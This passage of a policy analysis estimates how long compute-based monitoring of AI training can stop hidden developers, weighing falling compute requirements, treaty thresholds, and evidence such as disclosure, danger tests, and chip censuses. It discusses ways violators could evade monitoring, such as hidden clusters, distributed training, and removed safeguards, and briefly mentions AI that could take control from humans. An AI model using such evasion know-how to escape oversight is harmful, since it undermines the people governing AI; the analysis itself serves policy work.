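C is at least Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. With a factor of 4.5, c is 0.65. If open-weight models follow the best closed ones after half a year, the times are:

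| R today and yearly fall | Years until a large company can train the model | Years until an open-weight version | Years until a hidden developer can train it (F = 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28, factor of 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 13.3 |
| 10^28, factor of 10 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 10^32, factor of 2 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 26.6 |
| 10^32, factor of 10 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 8.0 |

If R is 10^25, large companies can already train such a model. Companies have probably done larger training runs than Grok 4's by now, which would further shorten the times for large companies. The calculations are rough because they assume that companies keep increasing their budgets at the same rate and use the best available methods. But in every row the release comes long before the crossing date, and no plausible correction would reverse that order.

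The nine cases therefore describe a world in which governments have stopped either the large training runs or the release of dangerous models. Without such limits, the crossing date hardly matters, because hidden developers can download a dangerous model. If R is 10^28 now and falls by a factor of 10 a year, it will be 10^26 in two years. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, developers will then be releasing more than 30 models above that size each year. Some of these will be closed and some won't be dangerous, but hidden developers would need only one dangerous open-weight model.

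Releasing a harmless model can also shorten the time before monitoring fails, if somebody can make the model dangerous with further training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. If ordinary fine-tuning were enough, a hidden developer who started from a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^24 FLOP more, which is within the unmonitored budget. But creating a major new capability could take far more, and the developer might then still need a cluster that supervisors can find.

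### Whether anyone would see it coming

Barnett wants governments to act early because he doubts that they would recognise a "point of no return" in advance. This is hard partly because nobody knows what a system will be able to do until it has been trained. He gives no values for R or F, and no date.

The formula supports part of this. Of the trends that worry him, smuggling and training across scattered sites increase F, automated AI research increases g, and the release of a dangerous model makes the calculation irrelevant. Governments can measure some of these trends, but they can't measure R for a danger that no model yet poses. Without R, they know roughly how fast the margin is shrinking but not how much of it is left.

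The damage would also be hard to undo. Barnett calls five of the fifteen developments he lists almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new approaches to AI, the development of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can run without human help. Governments can lower F again by collecting chips, though he considers that difficult, but they can't raise R because researchers would still know the published methods.

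One reply is that governments would get some warning, because the first dangerous model puts an upper bound on R. If the model took 10^27 FLOP, an invented figure, and R falls by a factor of 10 a year, a regime with an F of 10^24 has at most three years left. This gives the latest date when monitoring would fail, but not the earliest. The warning may also come too late to be useful, since the dangerous model would already exist.

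Barnett's argument is stronger when we account for the time needed to build a monitoring regime, because the point of no return then comes before the crossing date by however long the work takes. Suppose governments need three years to set up a regime with an F of 10^24. If they start today, there is a 33 per cent probability, the combined probability of three of the nine cases, that R falls to 10^24 before they finish. If they wait two years, the probability is 67 per cent.

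These percentages depend on the example's arbitrary weights and leave out the burden of an unnecessary regime. The evidence on R and g doesn't allow a government to be sure that R is 10^32 and falls by a factor of 2 a year. If it could be sure of that, it could wait two decades. Waiting until R can be measured would mean waiting until somebody trains the dangerous model.

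## Evidence that would narrow the range

A measurement is worth making if some possible result would change what people do. Decision theorists call this the value of information. If a government would build the same inspectorate whether monitoring will work for four more years or five, learning which is right wouldn't help it. Evidence that could move its forecast from five years to twenty would be very useful.

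### What it would be worth to know R or its rate of fall

In the nine-case example, monitoring with an F of 10^24 has a 67 per cent probability of failing within five years. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. It is largest when p is 50 per cent and zero when the answer is certain. Here the variance is 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.222.

Suppose somebody found out today's R exactly but still didn't know how fast it falls:

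| R turns out to be | Probability of failure within five years | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 100% | 0 |
| 10^28 | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 10^32 | 25% | 0.1875 |

The three values are equally likely, so learning R leaves an average variance of 0.125. This is 0.097 less than the original 0.222, a reduction of 44 per cent.

If we learn the rate instead, the probability is 33 per cent if R falls by a factor of 2 a year, 67 per cent at a factor of 10 and 100 per cent at a factor of 50. Weighting these cases by one quarter, one half and one quarter leaves an average variance of 0.167, so knowing the rate removes 25 per cent of the original variance. Removing the remaining 31 per cent requires knowing both R and the rate, because how much R matters depends on the rate.

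These shares depend on the assumed weights. Someone who rules out 10^25 and splits the probability evenly between 10^28 and 10^32 gets the opposite ranking, with R removing 25 per cent of the variance and the rate removing 50. The deadline matters too. With the original weights:

| Question | Removed by knowing R | Removed by knowing the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitoring fail within two years? | 67% | 11% |
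| Within five years? | 44% | 25% |
| Within ten years? | 10% | 60% |

Whether monitoring fails soon depends mostly on how close R already is to F, but whether it lasts a decade depends mostly on how fast R falls. Evidence on the current value of R is therefore more useful to a government deciding whether it still has time to build a monitoring regime, and evidence on how fast it falls is more useful to negotiators who want a treaty to last ten years. No real measurement would determine either number exactly, so the percentages are upper limits on what evidence could achieve.

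### Disclosing the compute behind dangerous models

The quickest evidence to obtain on R is already in AI companies' records. If a company has trained a model it considers dangerous, it knows roughly how much compute the training took, and that figure is an upper bound on R for that danger.

Suppose the disclosed figure were 10^27 FLOP and F were 10^24. Monitoring would then last at most ten years if R fell by a factor of 2 a year, and less than two years if it fell by a factor of 50. A government would learn much less from a figure of 10^30, because the true R could be far below it. Disclosure can therefore bring the forecast date forward but not push it back. If a second company later reached the same level with less compute, the two figures would give a first estimate of how fast R falls.

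Companies could round the training compute they report to the nearest order of magnitude. That would reveal little to competitors, and rounding would move the date by only about six months at a factor of 10 a year. Companies would also have to say whether the figure includes post-training and whether the model learned from a stronger one. Otherwise, a model that needed little compute because it learned from a stronger one could be mistaken for one developed independently.

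The lack of such figures from OpenAI and Anthropic also affects estimates of the rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives unknown training compute as one reason those estimates are so uncertain. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one participant expects that leaving out closed models makes progress look slower than it is. The European Union requires notification of models above 10^25 FLOP, but setting an upper bound on R takes a model's actual total compute.

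### Testing for the danger itself

Nearly all estimates of how fast R falls come from general benchmarks. A more direct method would be to choose a dangerous task, test many open-weight models on it, and find the smallest amount of training compute used by any successful model available at each date. That figure would be an upper bound on R for the task, and its decline from year to year would show how fast R falls for that task.

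Suppose, as an invented example, that the least compute used to train a model that could complete a simulated attack in half its runs was 3 × 10^25 FLOP one year and 6 × 10^24 the next. The requirement has fallen fivefold, or by 0.7 orders of magnitude. If it kept falling at that rate, a margin of four orders of magnitude would last 5.7 years, compared with four years at the tenfold annual fall that general benchmarks suggest. But if each compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true fall could be anything from 1.25-fold to 20-fold. A useful result would therefore need many models over several years.

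Government testers already run suitable tests, but they arrange the results by release date. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares two Chinese models released a month apart. On average, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack in "The Last Ones", while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment doesn't give either model's training compute, so readers can't tell whether methods improved considerably in a short time or Kimi K3 just used far more compute.

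Some evidence suggests that dangerous capabilities and general ones advance at different speeds. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, but its cyber capabilities were similar to those of one from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind closed models overall and four months behind in cyber. One model proves little, but a general benchmark would have understated this one's hacking ability.

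Testing models of several sizes from one developer for dangerous capabilities would help separate the effect of compute from that of methods, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did for general ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) comes close, finding in two families of open-weight models that larger models have greater dangerous capabilities once their safeguards are removed. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that the model size needed for a fixed score on general benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. But size alone doesn't determine training compute, because a model with a tenth of the parameters takes just as many operations to train if its developer uses ten times as much data.

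For gpt-oss-120b, outsiders have both a compute estimate, about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the results of a thorough test for danger. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used its own training methods to fine-tune the model as a capable adversary might, and concluded that the model still did not reach the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons or for cyber attack. This is modest evidence that 5 × 10^24 FLOP was too little for those dangers in 2025, but it does not set a lower bound on R.

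Extending this to dozens of models would require a common set of tests. *FUSE* (2026) finds that existing tests of dangerous capabilities are tied to one company, cover a single capability, or produce results that can't be combined into one profile. Cyber is the best place to start because open and closed models have already attempted the same tasks.

### Why test results are poor evidence of risk

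Even a complete table of scores would not settle R, because somebody still has to decide which score counts as dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once, so it has reached the dangerous level if one success is enough. It would be far below that level if the standard were another test, which asks models to exploit flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 ran code of its own choosing in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

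A simulated network also leaves out much of what makes real attacks hard. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers made sure that a path to the target exists. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that real attackers also have to choose targets, gain access, keep it and avoid getting caught. The paper distinguishes the lag between model releases from the time a particular attacker needs to find an adequate substitute for a restricted model, and from the number of attacks that follow. Government tests measure the lag between releases, but the harm depends on the time to find a substitute and the number of attacks.

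These gaps make models look more dangerous than they are, but others make them look less dangerous. Testers may fail to get a model's best performance, or test it with safeguards that a user could remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore argues that testers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, and should set a lower danger line for it than for a closed model. By that reasoning, R depends partly on how the developer distributes the model, since a developer can monitor and block users of a closed model.

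It can also be unclear why a model failed. AISI says it can't tell from its results whether a model that stalls halfway through an attack lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan. If the problem is keeping to the plan, better software around the model might let it continue without further training, and R would then be lower than the test suggested.

Experts outside the testing agencies share these doubts. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 of them in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that the limitations of model evaluations make it harder to set thresholds based on capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests can't detect kinds of failure nobody has thought of, but considers tests useful for adjusting a compute threshold over time. That use is reasonable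 because a series of tests can show roughly how fast the compute needed for a given task falls, even if the tests are wrong about how dangerous each model is.

Without such a series, governments may learn about a capability only after it has harmed people. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that people may not notice that open-weight models have crossed a dangerous threshold until one has been released and misused.

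### Larger experiments on efficiency

The evidence that better methods save more compute in larger runs comes from experiments below 10^18 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from there to 10^23. Repeating their comparisons at 10^20 and 10^21 would show whether the Transformer's advantage over older designs keeps growing. If it does, R should fall more slowly as it approaches a small F. Under the slowdown assumed earlier, R would fall from 10^28 to 10^24 in six years instead of four. If the advantage stops growing, a small hidden run would benefit from better methods about as much as a large one, but much of the measured progress would be unexplained again.

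These experiments are affordable. Twenty runs of 10^21 FLOP total 2 × 10^22, which takes 64 H100s about nine days at 40 per cent utilisation. At $3.44 per chip-hour, a 2024 rental price, this costs about $48,000. At 10^23 FLOP per run, the same study would cost nearly $5 million, too much for most universities but little for a government. Anson Ho says in his review for Epoch AI that Gundlach's project was short of compute, which is why its experiments were so small.

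The NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer competition, provides some related evidence. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, and they document every record. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used these records and older figures for GPT-2 to estimate that the operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. This is almost the same as the 1.58 a year that he and his colleagues had estimated for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP.

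The match is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, where the two periods overlap, the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold total improvement and the earlier experiments only 2.9-fold. Contestants also look for tricks that work at exactly this size, and the competition holds the training data fixed. Gundlach estimates that including better use of data would raise the rate to about 2.2 a year. A similar competition at 10^21 FLOP would be more informative, especially if entrants had to show that their methods also worked at 10^20 and 10^22.

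### Data on post-training

Better data on post-training would correct the estimated rate and show how much compute an actor has to add to an open-weight model.

Public data are too scarce to show a trend, but Epoch AI's review lists some partial figures. One study estimated that individual post-training techniques usually improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. Anthropic once informally estimated a gain of a factor of 3 a year, without explaining how it reached that figure. To replace these guesses, researchers would need the number of operations used in each stage of training and test results from before and after each stage.

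Z.ai could provide an unusually clear example by disclosing how much compute it used to post-train GLM-5.3, since it says only post-training separates that model from GLM-5.2. The figure would show how much compute it took to make a published model much better at hacking. If it were 10^22 FLOP, an actor with 16 H100s and Z.ai's methods and data could do the same in about a week. If it were 10^25 FLOP, the same cluster would need 20 years, and supervisors would have a good chance of finding a cluster large enough to do it faster.

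MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid post-training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for whole training runs. Sixteen H100s would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks. Data on how much compute dangerous modifications need would show whether they can be done within that limit, which is now guesswork.

### Developers who are short of chips

A monitoring regime would probably restrict research compute, so estimating how long it can work requires the rate of algorithmic progress under those restrictions. Barnett and Scher ask how much this progress depends on access to compute for experiments, and whether blocking that access might even speed it up by forcing researchers to be more efficient. Export controls have created something like an experiment. Researchers could compare how fast Chinese and American developers reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability,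 and see whether the difference changes when the controls tighten or loosen.

The comparison is far from clean. Chinese developers read published research, so their progress includes discoveries made with other people's chips. Some have smuggled chips, and outsiders don't know how many each company uses. If a company also learns from American models' answers, a practice called distillation, its efficiency is weak evidence of what it could do alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for the model's weaker results in cyber attack. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an April 2026 article by Ho on whether Chinese and open-model companies can keep up through distillation and talent.

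A large AI company could run a better experiment by giving comparable research teams different amounts of compute for a year, then testing each team's improvements in the same full-size training run. If a team with a tenth of the compute were 40 per cent slower, as the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed, a rate of one order of magnitude a year would fall to 0.6, and a margin of four orders would last 6.7 years instead of four. The teams would still have to avoid copying each other's results, which is difficult inside one company.

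### Counting chips and looking for hidden ones

Evidence on F has to come from the people who would do the monitoring. Barnett and Scher ask how many AI chips governments could not quickly locate, and how long different monitoring regimes would take to cover the rest. A census would compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips inspectors had seen. The difference would be an upper limit on the number of chips in hidden clusters. Epoch AI's estimates of ownership and smuggling are a start, but someone with access to private sales records could make much better ones.

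A field trial would test whether inspectors can find a cluster when they don't know where it is. One team would install clusters of known sizes in ordinary buildings and another would look for them. If the inspectors found all of 20 hidden clusters, they could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about one in seven. A trial that small could reveal that a regime fails, but inspectors would have to find about 300 in a row to show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in a hundred.

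The trial should include training runs of harmless models spread over several sites, to test how well measures against distributed training work before a dangerous model exists. Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though skilled adversaries might disguise those patterns.

In the nine-case example, if supervisors thought their regime's F was equally likely to be 10^22 or 10^24, finding out which would remove 11 per cent of the variance in whether monitoring fails within five years. Finding out R or the rate would remove more, but a trial that measures F also shows inspectors what they missed, so they can use it to lower F.

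Another open question is breakout time, or how long a state would need to carry out forbidden work after deciding to break an agreement. Barnett and Scher want estimates of how long it would take to build a covert data centre and to produce advanced chips from different starting points. Breakout time can shorten even while every state complies, if the stock of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause of this kind, after which developers resume with more compute than they had when they stopped. At the speed assumed for hidden clusters, a state that took back 100,000 H100s from monitored use could perform 10^27 operations in about four months. If its stock had doubled during the pause, it would need about two months. Keeping the estimate current would require regular chip censuses.

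### Which evidence to collect first

The following ranks are rough judgements. They apply to dangers that existing models have reached or are close to reaching.

| Evidence | What it measures | Rank by expected narrowing | Rank by speed | Time to a useful first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger tests ordered by compute and date | R and how fast it falls | 1 | 3 | months for R, years for the rate |
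| Training compute of dangerous models | upper bound on R | 2 | 1 | days |
| Post-training compute | rate, and what must be added to a released model | 3 | 2 | weeks |
| Larger scaling experiments | how the rate changes near F | 4 | 4 | several months |
| Chip census and detection trials | F | 5 | 5 | a year or more |
| Developers short of chips | rate under restrictions | 6 | 6 | several years |

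Danger tests come first because they provide evidence about both R and the rate. But they depend on compute figures, so disclosure should start immediately, even though an upper bound alone narrows the range less. The comparison with developers who have few chips comes last because its results would be very hard to interpret. The question still matters because halving the rate would lower the probability of failure within five years from 67 to 33 per cent.

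### What no present experiment can measure

None of this evidence establishes R for a system unlike any that exists. An AI that could take control from humans, or do all AI research alone, might need ten times as much compute as today's largest models, or a million times as much. Better data on the rate would help, but in the nine-case example, knowing the rate exactly would still leave 75 per cent of the variance in the five-year question.

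Testers can look for precursors of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to work for days without help. Barnett and Scher caution that it is unclear whether precursors that predict a dangerous capability will always appear before it. MIRI thinks scaling laws might allow some solid predictions during a halt, if progress on methods and data had effectively stopped. Those predictions would come too late to help a government decide whether to begin a halt.

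Barnett and Scher also suggest using more compute now to see what will be possible with less compute later. For example, testers could give an existing model a hundred times the inference budget that an ordinary attacker could afford. Whatever it could do with that budget would probably be cheap within a few years, so the test would give some warning of dangers within reach of current models. A much larger training run would reveal more about future models, but if it reached the dangerous capability, whoever ran it would already have built the system that monitoring was meant to prevent.

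## Setting rules while the range stays wide

Governments have to choose rules before anybody knows R. Some researchers conclude that large training runs should stop now. Others would use compute only to decide which models to examine, or would watch the largest developers and prepare before everyone else catches up. Still others doubt that compute is worth relying on at all.

### Forbidding large training runs

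Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe developers are not on track to learn how to control such a system before they can build one. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction unacceptable, and they say many experts put the risk at around that level. Their proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

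The treaty's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would apply only to new models. People could keep using older models trained above the limit, and negotiators could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors could monitor or pause them. An owner could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

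MIRI, where Scher and his co-authors work, would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right choice is to brake. It also expects the treaty to take a year or two to come into force, while R keeps falling. If R falls by a factor of 10 a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP will be able to produce a model when the treaty takes effect that would take 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP today.

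The lower limit, 10^22 FLOP, is meant to address secret research. Inspectors would let monitored runs use only methods that existed before the treaty, so anyone with a newer method would have to stay below 10^22 or hide the run. Besides its gamble on 10^24, MIRI is therefore betting that 10^22 FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with methods people discover illegally after the treaty. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method would need 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, the lower limit would still work, but only if inspectors could find every run above it.

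MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but argues that such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and that somebody might notice a run of that unprecedented length. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, but MIRI gave that little weight. This makes sense on its premises, because an easily enforced limit doesn't help if R is already below it.

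One critic of the treaty thought that 16 chips was too strict and arrived at 64. The critic started from the largest known training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which had not caused a catastrophe, and wanted a hidden cluster to need about 50 years to match it. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in methods reduces the target to 5 × 10^25. The critic assumed that each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 operations per second in use, and 50 years is about 1.6 × 10^9 seconds:

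5 × 10^25 ÷ (5 × 10^14 × 1.6 × 10^9) ≈ 63 chips

At the higher speed assumed for hidden clusters, the same reasoning gives a limit of 32 chips. The limit is proportional to the assumed R, so starting from 10^28 FLOP instead raises it to about 630 chips, and starting from 10^24 lowers it to less than a tenth of one chip. A member of the treaty's team replied that the choice between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 largely explains the disagreement.

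The critic's other assumption, that methods take 50 years to improve tenfold, is harder to defend. If R falls by a factor of 3 a year, they improve tenfold in about two years. A limit of 64 chips therefore gives the intended protection only if the treaty also nearly stops research.

### Using compute to choose which models to examine

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for risk. But regulators can easily estimate it before training starts, which they can't do with test results. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter, then testing the finished model to decide which safeguards it needs. The European Union's law works roughly like this. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it poses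 no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

It is unclear whether regulators should raise or lower such a threshold over time. Better methods make smaller runs more capable, which is a reason to lower it, but they also bring more small companies and universities over any fixed line, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that society may get better at defending itself against a given capability, so the rate at which R falls is only an upper limit on how fast regulators might need to lower the threshold.

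Erben, Heim and colleagues recommend that the European Union raise its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year, because the present threshold catches too many older models that are probably harmless. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and no regulator could examine 2,000 models closely.

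If a threshold rises while R falls, the two soon cross. Suppose R is 10^28 today and falls by a factor of 10 a year, while the threshold starts at 10^26 and rises with the largest training runs, by a factor of 4.5 a year. The threshold and R meet after about 14 months, and from then on somebody could train a dangerous model without triggering an examination. Erben and colleagues accept that capabilities will spread to smaller runs. They would deal with this through other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort, since regulators would already have seen those capabilities in larger models.

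That reply works for developers who declare their runs. To catch false declarations, Erben and colleagues would require two separate counts of a run's compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data. The two counts usually agree to within a factor of two. Regulators would also investigate any model that performed unusually well for its reported compute. Undeclared runs are harder to address, and Erben and colleagues think comprehensive verification is unlikely without new laws or international agreements.

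In 2025 they also warned that compute thresholds would stop working entirely if developers kept improving the same base model through post-training that used little compute, though they saw no sign of this yet. GLM-5.3 may be a sign of it, depending on how much compute its post-training took and which compute regulators count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, which would give GLM-5.3 the same total as GLM-5.2. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters.

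### Using the largest developers as a warning

There is an economic reason to expect that regulators will see a danger first in large models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) starts from the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. As the cost falls, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore keep their lead and usually discover new capabilities first, while smaller developers reach them later.

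How much later can be calculated without knowing R. R is at most the size of the first dangerous run, and has to fall only from there to a smaller actor's budget. The next table gives the delay if the first dangerous run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the smaller budgets stay constant:

| Who catches up | Largest run (FLOP) | R falls by a factor of 3 a year | Factor of 10 | Factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
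| a smaller company | 10^25 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| a hidden cluster of about 32 H100s | 10^24 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |
| one gaming card | 7 × 10^21 | 10.2 years | 4.9 years | 2.9 years |

These are upper limits if the smaller actors know the best methods. Large companies keep some of theirs secret, which could lengthen the delays.

Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this period. Large developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and tell governments the results. Governments could then restrict other things an attacker needs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and pay the leading companies to build defences with their more advanced models. Better AI might find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them with weaker models.

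This only works if defence is possible. Even a very capable protein model may struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Specialised models may also pose dangers that no large developer has encountered first. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's total. If a company publishes the weights of its dangerous model, the warning period disappears.

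Preparation helps least against a model that nobody can control, because the first one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that oversight of compute and better defences could both be inadequate against such a model, and that governments may need to restrict development itself. Their approach to loss of control can therefore end up close to that of Scher and colleagues. A warning of two or three years would be much more useful against cyber attacks, because people can repair software once they know its flaws.

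### Doing without compute

The researcher Sara Hooker thinks the connection between compute and risk is too unstable to support rules like these. Cohere, whose research lab she headed at the time, summarised her case in July 2024. Doctors can use birth weight to identify babies at risk because the relationship between weight and harm is clear, but a regulator who uses compute to identify risky AI models has to assume both that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous.

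Both assumptions can fail. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Researchers have also found tasks on which models get worse as training compute increases. The risk also depends on the training data, the safeguards and how people use the model. Hooker's supporters worry that developers will focus on staying below the threshold instead of making their models safer.

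The comparison with Falcon is weaker than it looks because it is based on parameter count, which doesn't by itself determine training compute. Another complaint in Cohere's summary, that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds, is out of date because about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They are meant as a filter, which doesn't have to measure risk accurately if somebody examines the models it picks out. The two sides are fairly close on declared models, since Cohere doesn't ask governments to abolish thresholds. It suggests combining them with other measures, letting them change over time and defining more clearly how to count operations.

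Her argument is a more serious problem for a treaty that relies on compute alone to prevent danger, because such a treaty needs R to stay above a particular number. But the alternatives she favours require a model that somebody can examine, so they don't help inspectors find a hidden training run. And if compute is a poor guide to which runs matter, inspectors would have to look for smaller ones too.

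### Limits measured in time

A proposal from September 2026 bases its limits on how long a violator would need to build a dangerous model. It is modeled on the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would limit models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the permitted models would need at least two to three years to build one that could improve itself without human help or carry out an attack with biological weapons. The target is two to three years because the estimate could be badly wrong, and governments should be confident of having at least one year.

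The limits would change with events. If a better method leaked, the authorities might order developers to destroy the most capable permitted model. They would reduce the number of chips anyone could hold if somebody released a stronger open-weight model. The author thinks current models are already too close to danger and would destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

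Time is a sensible thing to regulate, because governments can estimate how long they need to notice a violation and respond. But to convert two years into a number of chips, they need R and the rate at which it falls. A violator with two years would wait for better methods before starting to train. If R falls by a factor of 10 a year, the best run lasts 0.43 years, by the formula that Sevilla and colleagues used, so the violator waits 1.57 years. An R of 10^28 has then fallen to 2.7 × 10^26, and one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^22 operations during the run:

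2.7 × 10^26 ÷ (1.4 × 10^22) ≈ 20,000 H100s

Anyone with more chips than that could reach the danger in under two years. Repeating the calculation for the earlier nine cases gives these limits:

| R today (FLOP) | Factor of 2 a year | Factor of 10 a year | Factor of 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 150 chips | 20 chips | 1 chip |
| 10^28 | 150,000 | 20,000 | 1,300 |
| 10^32 | 1.5 billion | 200 million | 13 million |

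The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the same two-year rule could require tracking individual chips, or it could require no limit. The figures are also for a violator who trains from scratch. One who started from a permitted model would need less compute, so the limits would have to be lower.

Aiming for three years to be sure of one allows for a threefold error, but in the nine-case example with an F of 10^24, the time until monitoring fails varies by a factor of about 45. The comparison with Iran also fails because a capable AI model can speed up work on the next one, while half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone produce the other half. How fast R falls may therefore depend on which models the authorities permit.

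### What each mistake would cost

| Mistake | What people lose | Can they correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit too low | useful models that nobody may train, and the cost of inspecting harmless clusters | yes, by raising the limit, though not the lost years |
| Limit too high | protection from a dangerous model that somebody trains legally | not once copies have spread |
| Rules too early | years of expense and intrusion before they were necessary | mostly |
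| Rules too late | the chance to act before hidden developers can train the model or download it | probably not |

The harm from a low or early limit depends on what happens to a developer who exceeds it. An unnecessary examination wastes some of a company's time, while an unnecessary halt could deprive people of new medicines and other benefits for decades. Scher and colleagues add that under their proposed treaty, the United States would give up its lead in AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could expose secrets. They also see some danger of authoritarian abuse, though less than if countries keep racing.

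Erben and colleagues propose examinations starting at 10^26 FLOP, while Scher and colleagues propose a ban starting at 10^24. Regulators weighing only the burdens above would do the reverse and set the threshold for examinations well below the threshold for a ban. Erben and colleagues have in mind a regulator with limited staff who can correct the number at the next review, whereas Scher and colleagues are concerned about a mistake that would leave no one alive to correct it.

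Estimating the risk of waiting doesn't require settling that disagreement. In the nine-case example, if the regime takes three years to build, starting two years later raises the probability of finishing too late from 33 to 67 per cent. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if two years of the regime cost more than a third of the harm from finishing late, or more than a sixth per year.

For someone who rules out the lowest R and splits the probability evenly between 10^28 and 10^32, a two-year delay raises the risk from 12.5 to 50 per cent. Even for someone certain that R is 10^32, the delay raises it from zero to 25 per cent, because R might be falling by a factor of 50 a year. These three people would disagree by years about when monitoring is likely to fail, but each would find that the delay adds 25 to 38 percentage points to the risk. Whether they would accept the added risk depends mostly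 on how bad they think the harm would be.

The calculation assumes that a regime built in time prevents the harm, so starting early has to include setting rules on releasing dangerous models.
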